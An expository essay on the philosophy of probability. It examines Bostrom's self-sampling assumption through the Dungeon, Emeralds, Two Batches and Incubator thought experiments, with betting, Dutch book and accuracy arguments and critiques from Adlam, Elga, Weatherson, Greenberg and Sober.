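# The Dungeon and Emeralds thought experiments and the self-sampling assumption

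## What is the self-sampling assumption, and why does it need support?

Dungeon and Emeralds are thought experiments in the philosophy of probability. Nick Bostrom used both in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) to argue for what he named the self-sampling assumption, which is roughly the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers. In Dungeon, you are one of a hundred prisoners and must guess the colour of your cell's outer walls, which are blue for ninety prisoners and red for ten. In Emeralds, you hold an emerald and must guess whether you live in a century when three people received one or in a later century when five thousand did. Both answers look easy, but philosophers disagree about what justifies them and how widely the same reasoning applies, because the rule is also a premise of the doomsday argument. According to that argument, our place in the order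 of all human births should make us expect fewer humans in total than we otherwise would.

### Credence and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, that obeys the rules of probability. Your credence that a fair coin will land heads is 1/2. A conditional probability, P(H | E), is the credence you give to H on the supposition that E is true, and it equals P(H & E) divided by P(E). Bayes' theorem follows from that definition in a line of algebra:

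P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H), the prior, is your credence in a hypothesis H before you learn the evidence E, and P(H | E), the posterior, is the credence you should have in H afterwards.

An example with urns comes from Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. Two urns stand in front of you. One holds ten balls and the other a million, the balls in each carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and you have no idea which urn is which. You reach into the left urn without looking and pull out ball number 7. If the left urn is the small one, the probability of that draw was 1/10; if it is the large one, the probability was 1/1,000,000. With a prior of 1/2 for each:

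P(ten balls | number 7) = (1/10 × 1/2) / (1/10 × 1/2 + 1/1,000,000 × 1/2) ≈ 0.99999

The answer is still about 0.99 if the large urn holds only a thousand balls, as in Franceschi's (2009) *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*.

As Bostrom points out, your credence shifts because drawing number 7 is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, here a hundred thousand times more probable. The low probability of drawing 7 from a million balls doesn't explain the shift by itself, since every number is an unlikely draw. Evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses doesn't change your credence, however improbable it is.

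### Evidence about who and where you are

The number on the ball is evidence about what the world is like, namely which urn is on the left. Self-locating information, which philosophers also call indexical or *de se*, is instead about who, where or when you are. A prisoner in Dungeon could have a complete plan of the building, showing the colour of every cell, and still not know the colour of his own, because the plan doesn't show which cell he is in.

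An urn can also model this kind of information. In Bradley's *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, a coin toss determines whether an urn will contain one ball or two. The outcome of the toss represents the world as a whole, the balls represent locations within that world, and drawing a ball represents finding yourself at one of those locations.

The self-locating case differs from the urn case because no one picked you at random from the people in the world. With an urn, we know the probability of drawing number 7 because someone draws a ball at random. Bayes' theorem still applies to the self-locating case, but it needs a value for the probability that you would find yourself here if the world were a certain way, and the theorem does not supply that value.

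Bostrom's proposal for supplying it appears at the end of the book's third chapter, *Anthropic Principles*. One should reason "as if one were a random sample", and the sample comes from "the set of all observers in one's reference class". The reference class is whatever set of observers you ought to treat yourself as a random draw from. In use the rule comes to this:

P(I have property F | the world is w) = (members of the class who have F in w) / (all members of the class in w)

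This gives a prior. If you know something more about yourself, you update on it in the usual way.

The words "as if" matter because the self-sampling assumption does not require that anyone was actually picked at random. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had published a similar principle in 1993, on which your location among intelligent observers is "picked at random". Bostrom asks who did the picking. There is no evidence of any mechanism for it, such as God throwing darts at a map of the universe and making a body wherever a dart lands. The self-sampling assumption is a rule for assigning credences. Bostrom compares it with David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which you set your credence in an outcome equal to its objective chance if you know the chance and have no better information. Under the self-sampling assumption, you base your credences on known fractions of observers in the same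 way.

The assumption's exact status is less clear. In the journal article *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) describes it as a kind of restricted principle of indifference (the principle that you should give equal credence to hypotheses when you have no reason to prefer one). In his book of the same year, he denies that it is straightforwardly such a principle, because he means it to apply even to people who have always known who they are. He also does not insist that rationality strictly requires it, and thinks it is enough if many intelligent people, on reflection, have priors that fit it. He calls this formulation preliminary, and later in the book he replaces it with a rule about observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life.

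### The large-universe problem

Bostrom's main reason for wanting such a rule comes from cosmology, and the journal article sets it out at length. On the theories that cosmologists then favoured, space is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes. Black holes evaporate by emitting random radiation, and there is a tiny chance that one will emit any given physical object. That includes a human brain in exactly the state of someone reading a thermometer, whatever the thermometer shows. With infinitely many black holes, the probability that every possible human observation occurs somewhere is one. The argument doesn't depend on black holes, since random motion in a cloud of gas could also produce such brains.

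Now take two theories about the faint microwave radiation that fills space. On T1 its temperature is about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure. On T2 it is 3.1 kelvin. Suppose both theories imply a universe large and random enough for every observation to occur (a "Big World", B for short), and let E be the statement that someone observes 2.7 kelvin. Then

P(E | T1 & B) ≈ P(E | T2 & B) ≈ 1

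and by Bayes' theorem E cannot favour either theory. On T2 the people who see 2.7 suffer from illusions or live in freakish places, but they exist. The same goes for any other measurement, and for any other science, so long as we think we live in a Big World. This is worse than the familiar point that one can always save a theory by adjusting some auxiliary assumption. That point concerns only what is logically compatible with the data, whereas here the data do not even make one theory more probable than another.

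Bostrom considers the conclusion absurd, since astronomers plainly do learn from their telescopes, so he looks for the faulty step. Changing the evidence to "someone *correctly* observes 2.7 kelvin" does not help much, because if a brain can form by chance, so can a brain with a working instrument and a patch of space at the right temperature around it. Bostrom allows that structures as large as clusters of galaxies might be too big to arise in this way, but that would save only our knowledge of those structures, and the problem would remain for the rest of science. As Bostrom reads them, the older "anthropic principles" of the physicist Brandon Carter do not help either. According to these principles, we should expect to find ourselves only where observers can exist, but in a Big World a few observers turn up almost anywhere.

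Stated in full, our evidence is that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin (call this E′), which is a stronger claim than that someone does. A theory can make it certain that somebody sees 2.7 without making it likely that we do. Bostrom uses the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were random observers, to quantify that likelihood. Nearly everyone who makes the measurement properly gets 2.7 if T1 is true, but almost nobody does if T2 is true. E′ is therefore far more probable on T1, and the measurement counts as evidence again. Without such a rule, we could conclude only that a larger fraction of observers see 2.7 if T1 is true, and nothing would follow about what we should believe.

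The same article illustrates the calculation with a small case. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard; on tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. It was certain either way that someone would have a black beard, so that fact is no evidence about the coin. But by the self-sampling assumption, "I have a black beard" has probability 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

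It is hard to see how anyone could test theories in a Big World without some rule linking fractions of observers to credences. But the claim that we need some such rule is weaker than the self-sampling assumption, and Bostrom recommends only that we adopt the assumption or something like it. Any rule on which we are very unlikely to be freak observers would let us keep using the thermometer readings as evidence. To keep the mathematics simple, he also supposes that the number of observers is finite, though large enough for the problem to arise. If it is infinite, "the fraction of observers who see 2.7" has no clear meaning. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017) later presented a Bayesian framework meant to cover infinite populations.

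The rule therefore needs other support, and Bostrom looks for it in imaginary cases simple enough for us to judge the right credence directly. In the book's fourth chapter, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he compares the scientific applications to field observations and the imaginary cases to laboratory work, where the experimenter controls every variable.

### The reference class and the self-indication assumption

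The rule gives no probabilities until someone chooses the reference class, and Bostrom's wording leaves that choice open. In the journal article he takes the class, for convenience, to be all observers who will ever have existed. His 1996 preprint gives examples of how the choice can go wrong. If the class contains all humans and all oak trees, you are treating yourself as a random draw from a set that includes things you could not have turned out to be. If it contains everyone born on or after the day you were born, you are astonishingly early in the class, but only because you used your own date of birth to define it. Even without such classes, the choice could be every conscious being, only those with self-awareness, or only people clever enough to follow the reasoning, and in 1996 Bostrom knew of no convincing way to decide.

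Some people use the self-indication assumption alongside the self-sampling assumption, and others use it instead. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to the number of observers. This makes no difference when every hypothesis under consideration implies the same number of observers.

### Who wrote the cases

Bostrom devised Dungeon himself, but Emeralds comes from the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, a version of Bostrom's opening chapter, says Leslie was the first to discuss the doomsday argument in print. Carter had thought of the argument earlier but never published on it. Leslie used Emeralds to answer one objection to the argument. About two hundred pages later, again in defense of the doomsday argument, he presented Two Batches, which keeps the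 group of three and the group of five thousand but makes one all male and the other all female. Bostrom notes that Leslie never formulated the self-sampling assumption, and its general wording is Bostrom's. One can therefore agree with Leslie about how to bet on an emerald and still reject the rule that Bostrom draws from the bet.

Bostrom developed his part of this material over several years. His 1996 preprint introduces the self-indication assumption, then called an "axiom", and credits Dennis Dieks with first noticing its effect on the doomsday argument. The preprint does not include Dungeon or name a sampling rule, but it already contains the inference behind Dungeon. In its example, God tosses a coin a thousand times and makes ten people for each heads and one for each tails. About ninety per cent of these people were made because of heads, so you should be about ninety per cent confident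 that you were.

The cases appear in Bostrom (2000), *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. Dungeon is called "Prison" there and has the same hundred cells. Incubator, in which a machine tosses a coin and creates either one person or two, is called "God's Coin Toss". The thesis also includes Emeralds and Two Batches, both of which Bostrom credits to Leslie, but he modifies Emeralds so that the two groups are the only observers who ever exist. He left that condition out of the book. The rule also changed. The thesis version has you reason as a random sample from all observers, where "observer" is a technical term for whatever belongs in the class, so deciding what belongs means deciding what counts as an "observer". By 2002 Bostrom had changed the terminology, so the same difficulty became one of defining the "reference class".

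In the book the four cases come in the order below, each departing in some respect from the one before.

| Case | Do the observers live at the same time? | Do they differ in traits they know of? | Is their total number the same on every hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | Yes | No | Yes: 100 |
| Emeralds | No, centuries apart | Not as part of the set-up | Yes: 5,003 |
| Two Batches | No, centuries apart | Yes, in sex | Yes: 5,003 |
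| Incubator | Yes | Yes, in beard colour, once the lights come on | No: one or two |

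## Why should a prisoner in the Dungeon be 90% confident of being in a blue cell?

In Dungeon, the world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. The prisoners all know that ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, but none knows the colour of his own. Bostrom holds that each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and most of the people he asked agreed. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he also argues for this answer without relying on intuition alone, mainly by considering how the prisoners should bet.

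### Bets on the colour of the cell

If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety win and ten lose. If they think the colours equally likely and toss coins to decide, about fifty win. Leslie argued in the same way about emeralds, but Bostrom does not think counting winners is enough. All hundred prisoners would win if they followed a list that gave the right colour for each name, telling Harry Smith to bet on red, Geraldine Truman on blue, and so on. But they have no information that would let them pick out that list from all the others that pair names with colours. The average success rate is 50% across all possible lists and 82% across those with exactly ninety blues and ten reds, both below the 90% they would get by all betting on blue.

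Counting winners also fails to single out 90% as the right credence, because prisoners who are certain of blue make the same guess as prisoners who are 90% confident, and ninety of them win either way. Bostrom objects to certainty because ten prisoners will eventually step out and see that their cells were red. Someone who gave red a credence of zero could never learn this by Bayes' theorem, because a prior of zero stays at zero. He also objects that a person who is certain of blue would bet on it at any odds, even risking a fortune to win a penny.

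If all 100 cells were blue, each prisoner could deduce that his own cell is blue, so his credence should be 1. Bostrom finds it plausible that credence should approach 1 gradually as the number of blue cells rises from 90 to 100. That counts against staying at 50% until the last red cell is gone, but it doesn't settle what the credence should be with 90 blue cells, since it could rise gradually to 1 from many different starting values.

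To get an exact figure, Bostrom turns to the prices at which the prisoners would bet. Take a ticket that pays 1 if its holder is in a blue cell and nothing otherwise. Suppose that all the prisoners have the same credence p in blue, which is reasonable because their evidence does not differ in any relevant way, and that each will buy or sell the ticket at price p. If all of them buy, they pay 100p and receive 90, so the group gains

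90 − 100p

If all of them sell, the group gains 100p − 90. A bookmaker who can choose between buying and selling can therefore guarantee that the group loses money unless p is 0.9.

| Shared price p | What the bookmaker does | Prisoners receive | Prisoners pay | Group's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buys a ticket from each prisoner | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| 0.9 | Buys or sells | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Sells a ticket to each prisoner | 90 | 95 | −5 |
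| 1 | Sells a ticket to each prisoner | 90 | 100 | −10 |

The bookmaker must offer every prisoner the same bet, but he doesn't need to know who is in which cell. If he knew the colours and sold only to the ten prisoners in red cells, the group would lose 9 even at a price of 0.9.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, these arguments assume a link between a person's credences and the bets that person considers fair, but do not settle what is wrong with facing a sure loss. In the usual version, one person makes all the bets and bears the whole loss, whereas in Dungeon only the group is sure to lose. A prisoner who sells his ticket for 0.5 ends up 0.5 ahead if his cell is red, so he needs a further reason to care about the group's total.

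### How the prisoners got there

Bostrom argues that the 90% credence requires only "low-octane subjective uncertainty", so the prisoners need not have been assigned to their cells by lottery. They may have drawn tickets from an urn, but they could also have chosen their own cells before someone spun a wheel to decide which ones to paint blue. They may have been there since birth, or since the beginning of the universe. Even if the laws of nature dictate who is in which cell, 90% is the right credence as long as the prisoners don't know those laws or can't work out what they imply.

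This weakens another of Bostrom's arguments. To show that an individual prisoner has a personal interest in betting at 90%, he imagines repeating the experiment many times, with a shrewd outsider taking the other side of the bets. A prisoner who bets at any other odds can then expect to lose money. But that is true only if the prisoner moves between rounds, so that he is in a blue cell about nine times out of ten. If he has been in one cell since the beginning of the universe, he wins every bet on blue or loses every one, and repetition gives him no reason to prefer 90%.

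A prisoner's credence does depend on what they know about themselves. Suppose that ten of the blue cells contain polar bears instead of people. You know you aren't a bear, so you could be in any of ninety cells, of which eighty are blue, and your credence in blue should fall to 80/90, or about 89%. The answer is the same whether or not the reference class includes bears: if it does, you start from 90/100 and then rule out the ten cells with bears, and if it doesn't, you start with the ninety human prisoners. The calculation is also the same if the ten cells contain people with a birthmark on the right calf and you find that you don't have one.

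Bostrom concedes that Dungeon does not favour the self-sampling assumption over a plain principle of indifference. That principle assigns 1% to each of the hundred hypotheses "I am in cell 1", "I am in cell 2" and so on. Ninety of the cells are blue, so the probability of being in a blue cell is again 90%. Bostrom relies on the later cases to distinguish the two rules.

He also objects that the meaning of the principle of indifference depends on what counts as a reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. If any subjective inclination counts, the principle has almost no content, but if only solid statistical data count, it leads to contradictions. In Dungeon, for example, someone who applied the principle to the hypotheses "my cell is blue" and "my cell is red" would be 50% confident of each. The natural reply is that the ninety blue cells are a reason to prefer blue. That reply is convincing,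 but it depends on giving equal weight to the cells rather than the colours.

### Whose winnings count?

In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam discusses Dungeon and argues that bets of this kind reflect only the bettor's goals. In his group argument, Bostrom recommends the credence that maximizes the prisoners' total winnings. But most bettors want to win money for themselves, and rationality doesn't require them to care equally about ninety-nine strangers.

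Suppose instead that the prisoners agree to count money won or lost in a red cell nine times as heavily, perhaps because life is harder there. If everyone buys a ticket at price p, the weighted gain is

90 × 1 × (1 − p) − 10 × 9 × p = 90 − 180p

which is zero when p is 0.5. With these weights the prisoners should bet as if blue and red were equally likely. In general, if the weight on the prisoner in cell i is cᵢ, the group should bet as if each prisoner's credence in being in that cell were cᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The weights can be any numbers that aren't negative, as long as they aren't all zero. Adlam, borrowing a term from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, compares such credences to a "caring measure". Betting on a biased coin is different, because deciding that you want to win as much money as possible doesn't tell you how biased the coin is. You still have to toss it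 or examine it.

Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location*, a 2026 restatement of the argument, gives a more natural reason for unequal weights. In its example, researchers make seven duplicates of you, each with a different hair colour, and destroy your original body. You wake as one of the duplicates and must bet on your hair colour before you see a mirror. If you know that the red-haired duplicate will die very soon, you might sensibly ignore her winnings, since she won't live to enjoy them.

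One can accept all this about bets and still think the prisoner's credence should be 90%. A prisoner who bets on red to help the people in red cells need not believe that his own cell is red. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, describe a case in which a woman and her possible duplicate will suffer pain in proportion to the inaccuracy of their beliefs. If she wants to minimise the total pain, she has an ethical reason to adopt a credence other than the one Kierland and Monton think she ought to have on epistemic grounds. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on hats*, argue that a Dutch book against a group of rational people with common goals but different information is flawed because it treats credences as betting rates. *The puzzle of the hats* also describes a class of situations in which credences and betting rates differ.

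Adlam anticipates this reply. She assumes, for the sake of argument, that showing it is rational to act as if you had a certain credence is enough to justify that credence. She is right that without this assumption, it is even harder to defend any particular credence with bets. If rational bets don't have to match rational credences, her argument about caring doesn't refute the 90% answer, but the bookmaker's sure profit doesn't establish it either.

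### Names and memories

Adlam criticizes what she calls pure self-locating credences. You have these when you know everything relevant about what the world is like and are unsure only which person in it you are. Superficially self-locating credences also concern your position, but the positions you are considering belong to different possible worlds. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, you are wondering how long a certain human being slept, and someone else could wonder the same thing about you. A physical process determined the answer, so you can base your credences on what you know about that process. In the pure case, no such process made you one duplicate rather than another.

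Adlam treats Dungeon as a pure case when she discusses the betting arguments, but it fails her own test if the prisoners have names and memories. She holds that uncertainty is pure only if the people you might be have exactly the same experiences, since otherwise someone could pick you out by describing yours. In her example, two copies of a person have their hair dyed, one blue and one green, and one of the dyes makes the eyes sting. The copy with sore eyes doesn't know which dye stings, so she is asking whether the copy with sore eyes has blue hair, which is a question about what the world is like.

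A Dungeon prisoner who remembers being Harry Smith is in the same position. If he had a complete plan of the building that listed the occupant of each cell, he could look up the colour of his own. Before he sees the plan, he is uncertain whether the world is one where Harry Smith's cell is blue or one where it is red. Bostrom's prisoners seem to be like this, since he names two of them and lets others differ in their birthmarks.

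Adlam's strongest objection therefore does not apply to the case as Bostrom describes it. A visitor who knew only that Harry Smith was one of the hundred prisoners would also be 90% confident that Smith's cell was blue, and Smith can adopt the visitor's credence. But Dungeon then gives little support to a special rule about self-location, because ordinary reasoning from a known proportion already yields the answer. Since Bostrom specifies no process that put Smith in his cell, the visitor relies on indifference between the cells. Adlam regards indifference in ordinary cases as a useful rule of thumb, which works when the possibilities we treat as equally likely match the symmetries of the process that produces the outcome. For example, we assign 1/6 to each face of a die, but revise that if the die turns out to be weighted.

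### A dungeon of duplicates

The uncertainty in Dungeon becomes purely self-locating if the hundred prisoners are duplicates, with the same name, apparent memories and experiences. The list of occupants is then useless to you, because every entry fits you equally well. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends the principle that if several people in the same world are in states they can't tell apart from the inside, each should give equal credence to being any one of them. Each prisoner should therefore be 1% confident of being in any particular cell, and 90% confident of being in a blue one.

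Elga argues for the principle. In his main example, researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Let a be Al's credence on waking that he is Al. Elga adds a coin toss that has a 10% chance of heads and no effect on the duplication. Because the coin is irrelevant to who he is, Al should give credence 0.1a to "heads, and I am Al" and 0.9(1 − a) to "tails, and I am the duplicate".

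In a variant, Coma, the researchers allow only one of the two to wake: Al if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that one of the two combinations just mentioned is true. Elga argues that his credence in heads should still be 10%, because he has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss. If so, then

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

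Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. The man who wakes in Coma no longer knows that he is Al, and he has learned that he is Al only if the coin landed heads. His credence in heads therefore depends on a, how likely he thought it was that he was Al. If a is 0.9, the left-hand side of the equation is 0.09/0.18, so his credence in heads should be 1/2, which is consistent. It stays at 10% only if a was 1/2, which is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still think it reasonable to adopt equal credences when there is no reason to favour either possibility, but they deny that anyone can deduce them. Adlam objects to a different step. She thinks there can be a uniquely rational credence in Coma, where the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, but denies that it carries over to the case in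 which both men wake.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each slot on a fair wheel a precise probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because we have no good grounds for any precise probability. Weatherson thinks Al is uncertain in this sense about who he is, and that the coin toss in Coma becomes uncertain too. He compares Al to Jane, who knows that Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Before the race, she gives each number a probability of 1/6. When she hears that Mack has won, "the die landed on 2" becomes equivalent to "horse 2 won", and since she knows nothing about the horses, she no longer has a precise credence in either.

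Weatherson would represent such states of mind by ranges of credence. Al can treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range of 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1, so symmetry alone doesn't require a credence of 1/2. In a dungeon of duplicates, prisoners whose credence for each cell ranges from 0.5% to 1.5% have a range of 85% to 95% for being in a blue one. The bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from them if they buy tickets only at 0.85 or less and sell only at 0.95 or more. At those limits, the group makes 5 whether they all buy or all sell. So the sure-loss argument yields exactly 90% only if we assume that each prisoner has a single price at which he will both buy and sell.

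Weatherson also argues that Elga's principle fails when there are infinitely many duplicates. Each duplicate must then give zero credence to being any particular one, and those zeros do not add up to 1. This problem does not arise in a dungeon with a hundred cells. Azhar and colleagues note that Darren Bradley has defended Elga's principle against Weatherson at length.

The gradual series of dungeons is harder for Adlam to dismiss. If a hundred duplicates are all in blue cells, each should be certain of blue, and it would be strange if repainting one cell left them free to believe whatever they liked. Discussing a parallel case with simulated people, Adlam replies that the certainty can rest on a claim about what the world is like, which in the dungeon is that nobody with these experiences is in a red cell. One red cell makes that claim false, so the credence it deserves falls from 1 to 0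 however many blue cells remain, and Adlam sees no need for a gradual approach to certainty. This explains how the change could be sudden, but the prisoner still has to form some opinion about his own cell. On Adlam's view, he would break no rule of rationality by being 99% confident of red in a dungeon with ninety-nine blue cells. Many readers will find that harder to accept than an unproven principle of indifference.

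### Accuracy instead of money

Accuracy arguments do without bets altogether. Kierland and Monton measure the inaccuracy of a credence by the Brier score, the square of its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If every Dungeon prisoner has credence p in blue, the average score is

0.9(1 − p)² + 0.1p²

The average score is lowest, at 0.09, when the credence p in being in a blue cell is 0.9. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 1, so it distinguishes 90% confidence from certainty, which counting the winners could not do. Adding the scores instead of averaging them gives the same best credence, because the number of prisoners is fixed.

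Kierland and Monton also explain why someone who cares only about the accuracy of her own beliefs should consider the average inaccuracy across all the people involved. She doesn't know which of them she is, so the average is her best estimate of her own inaccuracy. This answers the objection that she has no reason to care about strangers. But the average is her best estimate only if she thinks she is equally likely to be each person, which is the point in dispute for duplicates. Adlam makes a similar point about truth in general, arguing that once we specify for whom a credence should be a good way of reaching the truth, we have already fixed the credence.

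People who disagree about whose accuracy counts can reach opposite answers. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, considers someone who builds a duplicate of her brain in a vat and switches it on. He argues that she should remain confident that she is the original, even if her evidence no longer favours that belief, because becoming unsure would predictably make her beliefs less accurate. It would also cost her money, since she could pay $0.90 beforehand for a ticket worth $1 if she once went to school, then sell it back for $0.60 after she began to doubt that her memories were her own.

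If the original and the duplicate both stay certain of being the original, their Brier scores are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If both divide their credence equally, each scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so equal credences do better if both people's scores count, but certainty does better if only the original's score counts. Schwarz's argument applies to people who once had better evidence about who they were. Prisoners who have been in their cells since birth never had such evidence, so the argument gives them no reason to depart from 90%.

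## What do Emeralds and its variant add?

The hundred prisoners in Dungeon are all alive at the same time. In Emeralds, three people each receive an emerald. Several centuries later, when a completely different set of people is alive, five thousand more each receive one. You have one of the emeralds and know all this, but you don't know whether you are living in the earlier century or the later one.

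If the reference class contains all 5,003 recipients, the self-sampling assumption gives

P(later century) = 5,000 / (3 + 5,000) ≈ 0.9994

or about 99.94%. People who never receive an emerald make no difference to this figure, because you know you aren't one of them. If every recipient bets on the later century, as Leslie recommends, five thousand win and three lose. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom says that his other arguments about Dungeon carry over too. The one about a sure loss for the group is a little stranger here, since people who live centuries apart could never share their winnings.

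### People who do not exist yet

Leslie offered Emeralds in reply to an objection to the doomsday argument. Bostrom doesn't name the objection, but Emeralds fits the complaint that you can't be a random draw from a group that includes future people, because they don't exist yet. Franceschi quotes William Eckhardt asking in 1997 how a random selection could give "the appropriate weight to unborn members of the population", and models the complaint with an urn that starts with ten numbered balls. If a coin has landed heads, someone will add 990 more after you draw. You draw number 5. The probability of drawing it was 1/10 whichever way the coin fell, so you have learned nothing about how many balls the urn will end up holding.

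If you hold an emerald, however, you don't know whether the second distribution has happened yet. The five thousand may not have been born yet, or you may be one of them, so you have no grounds for leaving them out of the calculation. Bostrom concludes that a reference class can include people who live at different times.

### Two Batches

In Leslie's variant, you know your sex but not the make-up of the world. Under a firm plan, three humans of one sex grow up in one century, and five thousand of the other sex grow up many centuries later. You learn that you are one of these people, and you know that you are female. Let L be the hypothesis that the large batch is female, and suppose that your credence in L is 1/2 before you take your own sex into account. By the self-sampling assumption,

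P(I am female | L) = 5,000/5,003

P(I am female | not L) = 3/5,003

and Bayes' theorem gives

P(L | I am female) = (5,000/5,003 × 1/2) / (5,000/5,003 × 1/2 + 3/5,003 × 1/2) = 5,000/5,003

The figure is the same as in Emeralds, but it is now a credence about what the world is like. A historian who found the plan could tell you whether L is true without knowing who you are. The figure also depends on your prior. If you started out 1% confident in L, you would end up about 94% confident.

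Leslie rejects the natural reply that someone with female genes was bound to find herself female whatever the sizes of the batches, and so learns nothing from it. He again counts winners. If everyone in the experiment bets that the large batch is of their own sex, five thousand win and three lose. Bostrom's further answer is to imagine that you were once ignorant of the fact in question. In *The Doomsday Argument*, the sixth chapter of his book, he explains that this is only a way to clarify your current conditional credences, so it doesn't matter whether you ever were ignorant. His 1996 preprint makes the similar point that it matters whether you have taken a piece of evidence fully into account, not when you acquired it.

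Applying this method to Two Batches turns the case into Emeralds. If you forget your sex, you know only that you are one of 5,003 people, so you should be 99.94% confident that you are in the large batch. Remembering that you are female gives you no reason to revise that figure, since you thought the large batch equally likely to be of either sex. If you are female and in the large batch, then the large batch is female.

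You now have the same evidence as a woman who never forgot. In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2001) says that someone who forgets and relearns her birth rank should end up with the credence she ought to have had all along. This assumes that credences should depend only on present evidence, which Schwarz denies in his case of the duplicated brain. But it is hard to see why amnesia should entitle one woman to be 99.94% confident while her neighbour, with the same evidence, stays at 50%.

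### How wide the class becomes

The argument in Two Batches works only if the reference class contains both sexes. If it contained only women, "I am female" would have probability 1 under either hypothesis, and your credence in L would stay at 1/2. Bostrom thinks one could construct similar cases for short and tall people, rich and poor, famous and obscure. Anyone who accepts them all must use a reference class whose members differ in many ways.

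In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the book's seventh chapter, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to real countries. If you didn't know whether Sweden or the United States had more people, finding that you were Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden did. Learning more about yourself, such as your passport details or genome sequence, would not weaken that evidence. He compares this to drawing a ball from an urn, where the draw is still random however closely you examine the ball afterwards. The Swedish example has the same structure as Leslie's, so it is difficult to accept one and reject the other, though some readers will find the Swedish one less convincing.

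Bostrom does set some limits. Rocks are not in the class, because a rock cannot bet or hold a mistaken belief, and you could never be unsure whether you were one. But he leaves four kinds of borderline case unsettled:

- beings with limited intellects, such as chimpanzees, Neanderthals and people who could not follow the reasoning
- people who don't know about the experiment
- people who could apply the rule but happen not to think of it
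- exotic minds, such as angels, superintelligent computers and posthumans

He expects these details not to matter for many purposes, but we can easily alter Two Batches so that they do. Suppose the two batches are humans and gifted chimpanzees, and you find that you are human. You should then be 99.94% confident that the large batch is human if your reference class includes the chimpanzees, but stay at 50% if it doesn't.

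### Proportions, chances and the present moment

Mark Greenberg reviewed Leslie's book in the London Review of Books in 1999. He criticized the doomsday argument, but several of his objections apply to any use of the self-sampling assumption. One is that the proportions in a group need not match the probabilities for its members. Suppose that 1% of young Floridians and 5% of old ones die each year, compared with 2% and 6% in Georgia. If 80% of Floridians are old but only 20% of Georgians are, the overall death rate is 4.2% in Florida and 2.8% in Georgia, even though both young and old people are less likely to die in Florida.

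Bostrom replies that this is true but irrelevant, because his rule concerns credences, not objective chances. The example fits his rule well. If you knew you lived in Florida but had forgotten your age, 4.2% would be a sensible credence that you will die this year. You should abandon that figure when you remember your age, because age is relevant information, but someone holding an emerald has no such information.

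Greenberg also argues that we are "necessarily alive" when we consider our place in history, so the reference class should exclude everyone who is not alive now. Bostrom thinks this argument relies on an ambiguity. You must be alive at whatever time you consider your position, but you can be mistaken or ignorant about what time that is, as you are in Emeralds. Recipients in both centuries can truly say "I am alive now", so this doesn't help them work out which century it is. If you left the later recipients out of your reference class, you would give zero credence to being one of them, even though you may well be.

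Greenberg also doubts that there is any sense in which you could have been born at another point in history. Bostrom answers that his rule doesn't require this, because it assigns credences to the possibilities you can't rule out. You can be unsure which century you live in even if you couldn't have lived in any other.

### Does the rule need a random process?

Greenberg also objects that nobody drew us at random from all the humans who will ever live. Elliott Sober develops this objection in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003). Leslie had defended urn models with the example of an arrow that hits you on a small island. To judge whether the archer aimed at you, you can imagine an urn containing a slip of paper for every square foot of the island, with your name on one of them. Sober accepts that model because archers have propensities, such as a disposition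 to aim at you or to shoot at random. But nothing has a propensity to assign people at random to places in human history, so he sees no reason to treat our place as if it were assigned that way.

Sober doesn't discuss Emeralds, but his demand for empirical grounds is easier to meet there. You know that 5,000 of the 5,003 recipients live in the later century, and you know of nothing that sets you apart from the other recipients. Someone who shares Sober's distrust of invented random processes could still base a bet on that frequency. In the doomsday argument, however, we don't know the total number of people.

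Sober also argues that the sampling assumption is false because its testable predictions fail. He reasons that if your position in history were a random draw, it would on average fall in the middle, so a species you belonged to earlier should tend to die out earlier. Since he has belonged to only one species, he considers organisations instead. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later. He takes the assumption to predict that, if both began at the same time and still exist, the Numismatic Association will disband first. He sees no such tendency among organisations in general.

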